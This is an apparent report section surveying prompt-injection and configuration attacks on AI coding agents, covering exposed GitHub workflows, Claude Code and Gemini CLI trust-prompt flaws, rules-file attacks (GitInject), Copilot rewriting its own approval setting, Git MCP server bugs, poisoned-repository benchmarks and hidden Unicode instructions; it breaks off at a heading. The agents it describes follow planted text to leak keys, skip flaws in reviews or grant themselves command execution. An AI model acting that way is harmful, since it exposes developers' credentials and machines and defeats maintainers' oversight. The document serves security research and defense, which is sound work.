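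The total also combines two different dangers. Only 103 of the exposed workflows passed a stranger's text to an agent that could use tools. In 419, the text could influence a model's output, and an ordinary script then acted on that output, for instance by applying the labels the model had chosen. Some workflows had both problems. Nearly four in five of the exposed workflows used a GitHub component called ai-inference, which sends a prompt to a model and returns text without giving the model tools. The more relevant number for agents with local tool access is therefore 103, or about 0.8% of the collection.

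The 419 workflows in which a script acts on a model's output need a somewhat different defense, because restricting an agent's tools does not restrict the script. Aikido Security, which disclosed an earlier group of cases under the name PromptPwnd, advises projects to treat a model's output as untrusted code. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend accepting only answers from a fixed list, such as the project's existing labels.

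The researchers prioritized 187 of the new cases, in projects that showed signs of use, but 102 of the repositories had no private channel for reporting a flaw. They formally reported the other 85. At the time of writing, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. Some of these received CVEs, including one in nnU-Net, a widely used tool for analyzing medical images. OpenAI acknowledged a report about Codex's issue-labeling workflow, which Worty and Madder had written about in November.

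The most useful finding for prevention is that workflows were exposed less often when their component could check who was starting the agent. Anthropic's main component for GitHub workflows can check whether the person behind an event has permission to change the code. It appeared in 5,212 workflows and 13 exposed cases, or about one case per 400 workflows. Google's equivalent, which had no such check when the researchers examined it, appeared in 244 workflows and 31 exposed cases, or about one per eight. The two components may attract different kinds of projects, so the check probably does not explain the whole gap. Maintainers rarely add protection of their own. Of the 881 workflows in which a stranger's text could have reached something sensitive, 335 had an effective guard built into the component, and 56 had one written by the workflow's author.

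## Rules and settings files that load with a repository: Claude Code and Gemini CLI

When an agent starts in a repository folder, its software looks for certain files by name and loads any it finds. Anyone who can change those files can therefore influence the agent from the start. An issue, by contrast, reaches the agent only when somebody asks the agent to read it or a workflow passes it along.

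Rules files, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI's GEMINI.md, contain text that the model reads before it starts on the user's request. Settings files configure the program that runs the model, and the program applies them without involving the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's settings control which model the agent starts with, what it may run without asking and which files it cannot read. Teams commit both kinds of file so that everyone who clones the project gets the same setup.

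When a user clones a stranger's repository and starts an agent in it, an attack can come through the rules file or the settings file. A harmful instruction in the rules file is prompt injection, which works only if the model follows the instruction, and another model might refuse. An attack through the settings file is not prompt injection, because the program may act before the model reads anything. It exploits an ordinary software vulnerability, so it works reliably on an affected version and the vendor can fix it with a patch.

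Disclosures often group rules files and settings files together because in both cases the victim opens a repository with an agent. A single attack can also combine an injected instruction with a settings file. In the Cursor case, an injected Slack message persuaded the model to edit a settings file, and the program then ran the attacker's command.

### What opening a repository set off in Claude Code

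*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that researchers at the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. In each case, the attacker's repository contained settings files, and the victim cloned it and started Claude Code in the folder. The flaws differed mainly in whether the harm came before or after the trust prompt.

They reported the first flaw in July 2025. It involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, for example to format code after every edit. Their test repository contained a hook that opened the calculator. The trust prompt mentioned executing files "with your permission", so they expected to be asked again before anything ran, but the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the prompt.

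Anthropic responded with a clearer warning. In its advisory, which appears in GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025), the company concedes that the old warning "did not properly document" that Claude Code could execute files in the folder without further confirmation.

The new warning also covered tool servers. A repository can list servers for the agent to use, and starting one runs a command on the user's computer. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought the warning would make users much harder to persuade, so they looked for an attack that needed no acceptance. They found that a repository could approve its own servers through its settings. This time the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt, before anyone could read it. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-59536, by making servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the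 repository's settings. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version and gives a severity score of 8.7.

CVE-2026-21852 exposed a credential instead of running a command. A repository's settings could redirect Claude Code's model requests to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent several requests before the user could answer the trust prompt, and each contained the user's API key, the credential used to identify and bill a customer. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could also open files that colleagues had stored in a shared workspace.

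| Flaw | What the repository controlled | When it took effect | What the victim did | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks (GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6) | Commands to run at set moments | After the trust prompt | Opened the repository and accepted the prompt | A clearer warning |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Tool servers to start | Before the trust prompt | Opened the repository | Servers wait for approval |
| CVE-2026-21852 | The address for model requests | Before the trust prompt | Opened the repository | Requests wait for trust |

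NVD's *CVE-2026-21852* dates the last of these fixes to version 2.0.65, but accounts of the fix differ. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point, Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the prompt. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* instead describes a ban on setting the address from a repository's files. Anthropic's current documentation fits Check Point's account better, because it describes most committed values of this type as taking effect once the user trusts the folder. Only a ban would protect people who accept the prompt without much thought.

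Donenfeld and Vanunu write that the key theft required no user interaction. The victim doesn't have to approve anything once Claude Code has started, but still has to open the attacker's repository with it. Anthropic makes the same point in its advisory for the tool server flaw, reproduced in GitLab's *Claude Code can execute commands prior to the startup trust dialog* (2025).

An attacker could get the victim to make that choice by publishing a useful-looking tool or tutorial. Donenfeld and Vanunu also warn about harmful settings hidden among the real changes in a pull request, or added from a colleague's compromised account. These routes seem more dangerous because the victim has good reason to trust the project. Reviewers may also miss the change, since developers tend to treat configuration files as harmless.

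Anthropic has since fixed several other flaws in the trust prompt:

- CVE-2025-65099 affected computers with Yarn, a program for managing JavaScript packages. Claude Code's check of the Yarn version could run code from the repository before the user accepted the prompt.
- CVE-2026-33068 let a repository suppress the prompt. Claude Code read a permission setting from the repository before deciding whether to show it, as OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) explains.
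- CVE-2026-40068 let a new repository pass for a folder that the victim had already trusted, though the attacker had to know or guess that folder's location. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068* lists version 2.1.84 as the fix.

In all of these cases, Claude Code relied on the repository's files before properly establishing that the user trusted them. Adversa AI criticizes Anthropic for fixing one setting at a time instead of reviewing everything a repository can control. Anthropic's documentation now describes a more general rule. Committed settings that grant permissions take effect only after the user trusts the repository, while those that block an action or require the user's approval apply immediately. This distinction is sensible because a stranger's extra restrictions can do little harm.

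### What a user accepts at the trust prompt

In May 2026, the AI security company Adversa AI reported that a repository could still start its own tool servers in Claude Code as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. Such a server can read private files outside the project.

Earlier versions of the prompt warned that the repository's list of servers could run code, and let the user trust the folder with the servers turned off. Version 2.1 replaced both with a general question: "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The "yes" answer was already selected, so the user could trust the folder just by pressing Enter.

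Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Adversa AI, the company's position is that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before that consent, while running code afterwards is allowed by design. Anthropic's advisory on the Yarn flaw, in GitLab's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025), similarly refers to "the user accepting the risks of working in an untrusted directory".

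Adversa AI objects that users lack the information to decide whether to trust a folder, though it does not dispute where Anthropic placed the boundary. It writes, "The trust dialog will not tell you what is about to execute." It argues that a reasonable person would take "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, and would not expect that choice to start a program with access to the rest of the computer. SecurityWeek called it debatable whether uninformed consent counts as consent in law.

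Adversa AI has the stronger argument about the wording, partly because of how Anthropic handled the hooks report. In that case too, the code ran only after the user accepted the prompt, but Anthropic still published an advisory and rewrote the warning because users might not have understood it. Anthropic would have had nothing to correct if acceptance were enough regardless of the wording.

It is less clear how much a better prompt would help. Adversa AI did not test whether more developers would refuse if they saw a list of servers, and it acknowledges that developers click through prompts like this dozens of times a week. It did compare the prompts in four command-line agents:

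| Agent | Mentions tool servers | Names each server |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

All four tools selected acceptance by default and started the repository's servers once the user accepted. Gemini CLI users had a better chance of noticing something odd, but users who pressed Enter without reading were equally exposed in all four.

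Adversa AI also pointed to an inconsistency in Claude Code. If a repository's settings would let Claude's built-in tools run without asking the user, Claude Code showed a separate red warning with refusal selected by default. It showed no such warning for tool servers, although a server can run the attacker's code without any action by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different parts of the product and that the red warning is an additional layer of defense.

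Anthropic's current security documentation describes a separate approval prompt for servers listed in a repository (Anthropic). Its guide to tool servers adds that a cloned repository cannot approve its own servers until the user trusts the folder. After that, the committed approvals appear to take effect, so a single acceptance may still be enough to approve the servers. That would leave the disagreement largely unchanged since May.

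Companies can centrally restrict which servers Claude Code may start, so they don't have to rely on each developer's judgment. A repository cannot override these restrictions. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI told Help Net Security that few organizations seem to use this option (*One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*). Anthropic did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

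### Gemini CLI when nobody is present

The argument that the user consented does not work for an unattended run, because nobody sees a prompt. The vendor has to decide in advance whether the program should treat the folder as trusted.

Until April 2026, Gemini CLI trusted the project folder when it ran in a pipeline, and automatically loaded configuration and environment variables from it. Environment variables are named values that programs read when they start, and some of them can change what a program runs. If a project used Gemini CLI to review pull requests from strangers, the workflow would copy a stranger's files onto the runner. Gemini CLI would then load the stranger's settings without the model having to follow any instruction. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces Google's advisory of 24 April, which warns that this could let an attacker run code on the machine.

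Corgea's *Gemini CLI* links the advisory, GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, to CVE-2026-12537, which was not yet in Google's text. The advisory's score of 10.0 also covers the ignored tool limits that Pillar Security exploited, but the two flaws need different defenses. A tool limit restricts what the model can do after it reads hostile text, but it does not prevent the program from loading hostile settings.

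Google fixed this by making unattended runs follow the same rule as interactive ones. From version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI does not load a folder's settings until someone has explicitly marked the folder as trusted. In a pipeline, a maintainer does this in the workflow file.

Google called this a breaking change because workflows that relied on automatic trust would stop loading their settings until a maintainer updated the workflows. Most projects using Google's GitHub component would receive the new version automatically, but those that had pinned an older version had to upgrade manually.

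The change makes the safe behavior the default, but safety still depends on maintainers. Google advises them to mark the folder as trusted if a workflow handles only trusted contributions. If it handles strangers' contributions, Google advises them to follow its guidance on securing the workflow before marking the folder as trusted. A maintainer who skips the guidance and marks the folder as trusted just to get a broken workflow running again would restore much of the old risk. Like installing an automatic workflow, this choice comes before any attack and does not count as a victim's action.

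Claude Code has a different default for tool servers. According to Anthropic's guide, unattended runs load a repository's servers without asking because they cannot show the approval prompt. Users who know to do so can block particular servers or exclude the repository's settings entirely.

Adversa AI demonstrated the risk in its own test repository. When the pipeline ran Claude Code, a server listed in the repository started and sent out the runner's environment variables, including a fake secret the researchers had planted. On a real project, GitHub's default restriction on forks and the permission check in Anthropic's GitHub component would limit such an attack. The danger is greatest for projects that have relaxed these protections to review outside contributions automatically.

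### Rules files against pull request text

Security researchers were testing rules files before pipelines became a common target. AIShellJack, a 2025 testing framework, placed 314 attack texts in rules files for code editors. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks had an 84% success rate at running malicious commands in GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The tests used the agents of the time in an editor with a developer present, so the figure is a poor guide to current products. Other researchers showed that attackers could use invisible characters to hide instructions in rules files.

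GitInject, first released in June 2026 and since revised, tests what happens in a pipeline. The attacker opens a pull request that adds or changes a rules file. The workflow copies the proposed files onto the runner for the agent to review, and the agent's software loads the rules file as the project's own guidance before any maintainer has accepted the change. In Novee's attack on Codex, by contrast, the attacker needed an earlier run to alter the rules file.

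For each test, the framework creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits the attack and checks the result. Isbarov and colleagues ran eleven attack scenarios against five workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They repeated each test five times and got the same outcome every time on GitHub. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

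The researchers used real workflows because details of the runner often decide whether an attack works. To check this, they ran comparable attacks in three existing simulators. Of the 69 comparable cases, 14 succeeded on GitHub. The best simulator detected four of these, and the other two detected none.

The two main kinds of attack through a rules file tried to make the agent either reveal a credential or leave a security flaw out of a code review. The second kind used a pull request that added code with a security flaw and a rules file that excluded such code from the review. Claude reported the flaw when there was no rules file, but when the file was present it followed the restriction and commented only on other matters. This attack did not require the agent to run any commands, and a maintainer is unlikely to notice that a comment is missing.

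The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model, by carrier:

| Model | Pull request or issue text | Rules file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
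| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in pull request or issue text, but only two resisted every attack in rules files. The table leaves out an attack that made the agent do a lot of expensive work. This attack succeeded through pull request text against every provider's agent, probably because it involved more of what the agent was already doing. The researchers put the cost to a project using Claude Opus 4.7 at $1.11 per pull request.

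### Why a rules file carries more authority

Isbarov and colleagues attribute the difference to how each text reaches the model. Pull request text arrives as task material, and vendors have trained their models to be suspicious of instructions in such material. A rules file arrives as guidance from whoever runs the agent. Anthropic's GitHub component, for instance, explicitly instructs the model to read and follow CLAUDE.md. Once the software has loaded a stranger's file this way, the model cannot reliably distinguish it from one the project's owner wrote.

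The best evidence comes from paired tests, in which the researchers kept the model and workflow the same and delivered an equivalent instruction through a rules file and through a pull request. They made 14 comparisons, using the seven models that had followed a rules file. In ten, the attack succeeded only through the rules file. In one pair, all three Gemini models refused in every run to reveal a Google key when the request came in the pull request text, but complied in every run when it came in GEMINI.md.

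The exact wording did not seem to matter much. Isbarov and colleagues had a model write ten new versions of each instruction for two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked in the rules file and none worked in the pull request text.

These results support the claim that carriers differ in authority, but the size of the effect is less certain. The researchers ran each test only five times, and they calculate that an attack that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of up to about 43%. They also changed Google's workflow from its default setup to use a trigger that gives strangers' pull requests access to secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning, so the theft of the Gemini key applies only to projects that have chosen it.

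A text's authority also depends on the platform and the model. The team repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The rules file attack worked in every run on both platforms. The pull request attack failed on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but leaked a credential in all five runs on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect the Hugging Face agent did not separate the two kinds of text, though they did not confirm this.

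Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused harmful instructions even in a file they had been told to obey. Both were the newest models tested from their companies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest tested from Google, followed both attacks. Newer models may do better, but a project would be unwise to count on it, since genuine rules files are useful because the model follows them.

The researchers also measured how well changes to the workflow stopped the nine attacks that arrived through pull requests:

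- Keeping GitHub's credential out of the copied files left six attacks working and did not interfere with any of five ordinary review tasks.
- Restricting the agent's tools left five working. It stopped the thefts that relied on commands, but could not protect the agent's judgment.
- Removing Markdown files, the format of all the rules files tested, left three working.
- Combining these three measures left two working, and the agent could still complete four of the five ordinary tasks.

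Running the agent only for trusted contributors stopped all nine attacks, but it denied automatic review to everyone else. This restriction would not help against a harmful rules file that a maintainer had already merged, because the agent would load the file from the project.

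## README files and source files in a cloned repository

An agent loads a rules file when it starts, but it opens a README or source file only when a task leads it there. The agent then receives the file's contents as data. For an attack through one of these files to work, the victim must obtain the repository, usually by cloning it, and then make a request that leads the agent to the file.

That request can be ordinary, because programmers often ask agents to explain unfamiliar code. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues edited the READMEs of 100 open-source projects to include an instruction to run a harmless script, then asked an agent to explain each project. The agent opened the README in about 89% of 1,261 sessions and ran the script in about 35%.

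The attack succeeded in 44.0% of sessions on the least modular projects and 26.5% on the most modular, although the agent opened the README almost as often in both groups. In a smaller test with source files, the success rate was 38% for files two folder levels deep and 8.5% for files four levels deep, largely because the agent opened the deeper files less often.

These rates come from one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and probably don't apply to the strongest current models. Real attacks in README files also appear to be rare. The tested agent could run commands without asking anyone, whereas commercial agents usually ask the user first. The attacks disclosed against Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot in the summer of 2025 worked because of faults in that approval step.

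### Gemini CLI and a harmless-looking approval

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported that a README could lead Gemini CLI to send a user's credentials to an attacker. The instructions were inside a long, standard software license. An experienced programmer would recognize the license and stop reading, but the model read all of it.

The victim opened the project with Gemini CLI, asked about the code, and approved a command that searched the README for setup instructions. The attack depended on the victim also accepting Gemini CLI's offer to allow that command for the rest of the session. Because of a weak check, Gemini CLI then treated a harmful command as one the victim had already allowed, and a display flaw kept the harmful part off the screen. The demonstration sent the victim's environment variables, which often contain passwords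 and keys, to the researchers' server.

The approval prompt, normally the victim's best chance to stop an attack, gave almost no protection here. Gemini CLI showed an accurate prompt for a harmless search and no prompt for the theft. Tracebit expected many users to allow the search for the whole session, which seems plausible, though it did not test this with real users. Tracebit calls the attack reliable but gives no success rate.

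Google first rated the report low severity, then raised the rating sharply on 23 July. Version 0.1.14, released two days later, displayed the whole command and asked the user to approve each additional program in it. Several other people had independently found the weak command check in the month before the fix.

Google told Tracebit that its security model relied on sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited part of the computer, and that Gemini CLI showed a permanent red warning when run without a sandbox. But Gemini CLI ran without one by default, so a new installation showed the warning. Tracebit also tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and neither appeared vulnerable. Both checked commands more strictly, and their models were less likely to follow the injected text.

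Users had little evidence of whether an attack had already affected them, because the logs Tracebit found recorded their requests but not the agent's replies or tool calls.

### Copilot and its own settings

CVE-2025-53773 affected GitHub Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Copilot asked for approval before running commands but not before editing files in the open project. One of those files could contain the setting that controlled whether Copilot asked. Injected text led the agent to change that setting, after which it could run commands on the developer's computer without approval.

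In Embrace The Red's article *GitHub Copilot*, Johann Rehberger put the injected instructions in a source file and asked Copilot about that file. He chose a source file because it was the easiest to test, and notes that a web page, an issue or a tool's reply could carry the same instructions. The security company Persistent Security found the flaw independently and put its instructions in a README file. In its *Part III*, the victim clones a project and asks Copilot to review the code. The instructions opened the calculator in both demonstrations.

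VS Code showed developers each change to the settings file, with buttons to keep or undo it. However, GitHub explains that the editor had already saved the file, so "keep" did nothing, and any program watching the file could react before the developer reviewed the change. Cursor had the same problem with its list of tool servers.

Persistent Security reports that the attack worked on several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but gives no success rates. Both disclosures warn that an agent could copy the instructions into other projects, where they would reach more developers. This is possible in principle, since coding agents edit and publish files. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw the day after publication and found no sign that anyone had used it in real attacks.

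Microsoft released a fix in August 2025. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives a severity score of 7.8 and lists versions of Visual Studio 2022 before 17.14.12 as affected. Both demonstrations took place in VS Code, which is a separate product, so a company that checked its software against the record could overlook VS Code.

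GitHub reported that VS Code no longer let the agent edit files outside the open project, and that an upcoming version would require confirmation before the agent edited sensitive files, such as configuration files. The confirmation requirement matters more for this flaw because the settings file was inside the project. According to VS Code's current documentation, this protection covers supported edits but does not stop the agent from reading sensitive files or guarantee that a command or another tool won't change them.

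The problem continued after the August fix. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces a November 2025 post in which a researcher reports a bypass that Microsoft then fixed as CVE-2025-64660. In December, *RCE via Indirect Prompt Injection in VSCode with Github Copilot* (veganmosfet, 2025) described another attack that ran code on the developer's machine. The carrier was again a README, and the victim only cloned the project and asked for a summary.

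Other agents could also change their own permissions. Rehberger published a report a day in the first half of that August, covering about ten AI products. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) noticed that several of the attacks used a permitted file edit to give the agent more dangerous powers. Amp, another coding agent, had a very similar flaw, which its developers fixed. Vendors left many of the other reported problems unfixed. Willison thinks these were mostly cases where a fix would make the product much less useful. Protecting a settings file reduces usefulness comparatively little, since users rarely need an agent to change its own permissions.

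GitHub advises developers to open unfamiliar projects in VS Code's restricted mode. This is safe, but it turns off Copilot Chat, so developers cannot use Copilot to check whether a project deserves trust. For that purpose, GitHub's other suggestion is better, which is to open the project in a container or on a temporary cloud machine, where the agent's commands cannot easily reach the developer's own files.

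### Unsafe tool arguments in Anthropic's Git server

Git records the history of a project's files. Anthropic maintains an official tool server, mcp-server-git, that lets an agent use Git. The model gives the server's tools arguments, or values, such as the folder to work in and the version to compare.

The security company Cyata found that Anthropic's official Git MCP server did not properly check some of the arguments it received from the model. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* (January 2026) names a README, an issue and a web page as possible carriers for injected instructions. The victim would need to have the server connected and ask for something that led the agent to the attacker's text, which could then influence the arguments the model wrote.

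| Flaw | What the server failed to check | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where an agent could create a new Git repository | Anthropic removed the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether an argument was really the name of a version | The server rejects anything else |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether a request stayed inside the repository the user had chosen | The server enforces the limit |

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) reports that version 2025.9.25 removed the tool. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) report that the other two fixes came in version 2025.12.17, and they list severity scores of 6.3 and 6.4, respectively. Cyata recommends version 2025.12.18 or later, so that is the safer version to check for.

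An attacker could use these flaws to delete files or to load private files into the model's context, but would still need a way to get the loaded files out. Running code required a second tool that could write files, and CVE-2025-68145 matters only to users who had set a limit, so Cyata's claim that the flaws work in any configuration is too broad. Most coding tools at the time could write files, though, either through another tool server or by themselves.

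Cyata explains in detail what the server did with a harmful call, but does not report how often a model would make one after reading a README or whether users saw approval prompts. Whether prompts appear would depend on the agent's software, since the same server works with many agents.

Anthropic took almost six months to resolve the reports. Cyata sent the first on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic marked it as informative the next day. In July, Cyata sent a second report that showed file deletion and code execution. Anthropic then reopened the case, accepted it in September, and assigned the three CVEs on 17 December.

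A patch could correct Anthropic's server because, unlike GitHub's tool server in the Invariant attack, it had exceeded the limits its user set. After the patch, the model can still follow instructions in a stranger's README, but the resulting Git calls can do much less damage.

### What the user asks the agent to do

None of these disclosures measured how much the victim's request affects the risk. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). The benchmark uses 20 real open-source projects, five in each of four programming languages, with added code that would send a secret from the machine to an outside server.

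Unlike the disclosures, CIPR planted malicious scripts, not instructions addressed to a model. The attack works if the agent runs the code during its task, even if the model never abandons the user's request. A programmer who ran the same tests by hand would lose the same secret. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent notices dangerous code before running it, which is related to resisting injected text but not the same.

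The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. The runs differed in the task, the wording of the request, and the extra instructions given to Codex. Codex ran in an isolated container and could act without approval. An attack counted as successful only if a mock server received the secret. A language model judged whether Codex had warned the user, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 186 of 192 sampled runs.

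| User's request | Location of the malicious code | Attack succeeded | Agent gave a warning | Task completed without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Set up the project | Build configuration | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the user asked Codex to run the tests as when they asked it to fix a bug. The malicious code was in a test file in both cases, so its location does not explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent fixing a bug reads and edits more selectively, so it is less likely to run the affected file. Codex almost never gave a warning during these tasks, so the low rate does not mean that it was more alert.

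The comparison between running tests and setting up a project is harder to interpret, because the malicious code was in a different kind of file for each task. In runs without extra instructions, Codex read the affected file in 72% of test runs and 86% of setup runs. When it read the file, the attack succeeded in 51% of test runs and 26% of setup runs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent treats build configuration as something to inspect and test files as something to run. In one matched pair from axios, a popular JavaScript library, Codex flagged a suspicious installation step during setup but repeatedly ran the planted code in a test file without comment.

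The wording of the request mattered less. The researchers derived three styles from screenshots of real requests on social media and compared them with a plain baseline. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the baseline wording, 26.5% with requests full of typing errors, 21.1% with chatty, vague ones, and 20.5% with very short, indirect ones. After adjustment for the other factors, only the reduction for short requests was statistically significant.

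In one passage, the researchers attribute this reduction to more thorough exploration by the agent. In their case study, however, a short request led Codex to run fewer tests, so it never reached the malicious one. The overall figures fit the case study better, because short requests also led to fewer completed tasks and did not increase warnings. If the agent is safer only because it does less of the work, users would gain little by writing vague requests.

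### Why security rules raised more warnings than they prevented attacks

CIPR also tested whether explicit security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code, would help. It compared runs with no extra instructions, runs with ordinary skills (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work), and runs with skills plus security rules. Adding the rules to the skills raised the warning rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. Attack success fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference within the margin of error, and was 22.6% with no extra instructions.

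Zhu and colleagues report that the warning often came during or after the theft. A warning that late might help the user replace a stolen password, but it cannot undo the leak. They recommend that the surrounding software block further action as soon as the agent raises an alarm. They also recommend a separate check of test and configuration files before anything runs.

Day and colleagues got a better result from a similar rule. When they added an AGENTS.md file telling the agent not to run scripts or commands found in repository files, the success rate of attacks through the README fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. The studies used different models and agents, so the figures are not directly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that an agent can explain a project without running the script its README tells it to run, but cannot run the project's tests without running its code.

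Zhu and colleagues repeated the part of the experiment without skills or rules on three other combinations of agent and model. Running tests was the riskiest task in all of them, but the overall rates varied widely:

- Codex with GPT-5.5: 23.0%
- OpenCode with GPT-5.4: 7.7%
- Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6: 6.6%

Codex with GPT-5.4 had a rate of 22.6% under the same conditions, about three times the rate for the same model in OpenCode. The agent's software seems to matter a great deal, but part of the difference may come from unfinished tasks. OpenCode completed fewer tasks than Codex, and the results record no completed tasks for Claude Code in 610 runs. Either many of those runs stopped early or the scoring failed, so Claude Code's low rate does not prove better judgment.

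The researchers did not test agents that ask for approval. An approval prompt might have stopped some of the attacks during setup, where an unusual installation step can stand out. It would probably help less with tests, because a user who has just asked the agent to run them has good reason to approve the command.

### When the agent picks the wrong repository

In all of these cases, the victim starts with a repository that already contains the attacker's material. A July 2026 study shows that the victim can also ask for a genuine project and receive the attacker's project instead.

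Programmers often remember a project's name but not the account that owns it. An agent asked to clone a project by name alone has to work out the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the addresses of ten popular projects created in 2025. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers, compared with 0.9% for five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018. The researchers think the older projects were in the models' training data and most of the newer ones were not.

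When an assistant guesses a repository's address wrong, it usually finds nothing or an unrelated project, but the mistake is dangerous if an attacker controls the repository at that address. The researchers tested this with a repository of their own by asking six coding assistants to clone one popular project. In 120 trials, the assistants fetched the researchers' repository 72 times and ran its script, which simulated credential theft using fake credentials, 44 times. The full attack's success rate ranged from 20% of trials with Gemini CLI to 65% with Windsurf. The models often got this project's owner wrong, so these rates do not describe clone requests in general.

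Gemini CLI and Cline often read the README without being asked after cloning the repository. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat generally waited for a follow-up, such as a question about how to run the project. Some assistants also ran the script without an approval prompt under their default settings.

This changes what the attack requires from the victim. Cloning a stranger's project normally counts as choosing the attacker's item, and a careful person can avoid it by using only well-known projects. Here the victim chooses a well-known project and makes one or two ordinary requests. The agent makes the mistake, and the victim may not notice because the downloaded folder has the expected name.

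If users give a repository's full address, including the owner, the agent doesn't have to guess it. Agents can also avoid most errors by searching the web first. Spira and colleagues tested three models in Cursor's command-line agent and found that the agent identified the right repository in 93.4% of cases when it searched and in 0.9% when it did not. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested separately in the same agent, searched in 73% of runs and never chose a wrong repository in its 155 valid runs.

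## Hidden text: invisible Unicode and HTML comments

Hidden text conceals instructions inside another carrier, such as an issue, README or rules file, and reaches the agent only when the agent reads that carrier. A programmer who reads the carrier before giving it to an agent is much less likely to notice an attack if the instructions are hidden.

RoguePilot, an attack on GitHub Copilot, shows that injected instructions don't have to be hidden for the model to follow them. The carrier was a GitHub issue, and the victim was a developer using Copilot in Codespaces, GitHub's cloud development environment. Orca Security first used visible instructions, and Copilot followed them. Developers could easily have flagged that text as malicious, so Orca then hid the instructions in an HTML comment. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

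Hiding the instructions also leaves the victim's steps unchanged, but the victim takes them with less information. In Guan's attack on Copilot, which used an HTML comment too, a maintainer still had to assign the issue. Willison similarly notes that a user may assign an innocuous-looking issue to Jules, a Google coding agent that followed invisible instructions in August 2025.

### Why a person and an agent see different documents

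Three kinds of concealment exploit the difference between the formatted page that people see on GitHub and the raw text that most agents receive.

- **HTML comments** are missing from the formatted page, but anyone who opens the raw text can read them.
- **Invisible Unicode characters** have no visible shape. Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, and some of its invisible characters have ordinary jobs, such as controlling how Persian letters join. They usually stay invisible in the raw text too, unless the editor marks them.
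- **Styling** can shrink text to nothing or match its color to the background. GitHub strips most styling of this kind, but other sites that republish a README may keep it.

A model can sometimes read invisible characters because its software turns them into tokens like any other text. Security researchers have known since 2024 that several leading models follow instructions written in them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). That paper uses the technique to help teachers detect answers that students copied from a chatbot.

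News about invisible characters often concerns dangers other than prompt injection. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* describes a March 2026 campaign in which attackers used these characters to hide malicious program code. The code was not a message to a model, so those 151 repositories are not evidence of prompt injection.

Invisible characters can also hide part of a command from the person approving it. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fix for this flaw. Gemini CLI had a similar display flaw in 2025, but its users saw no approval prompt for the harmful command.

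### The Rules File Backdoor

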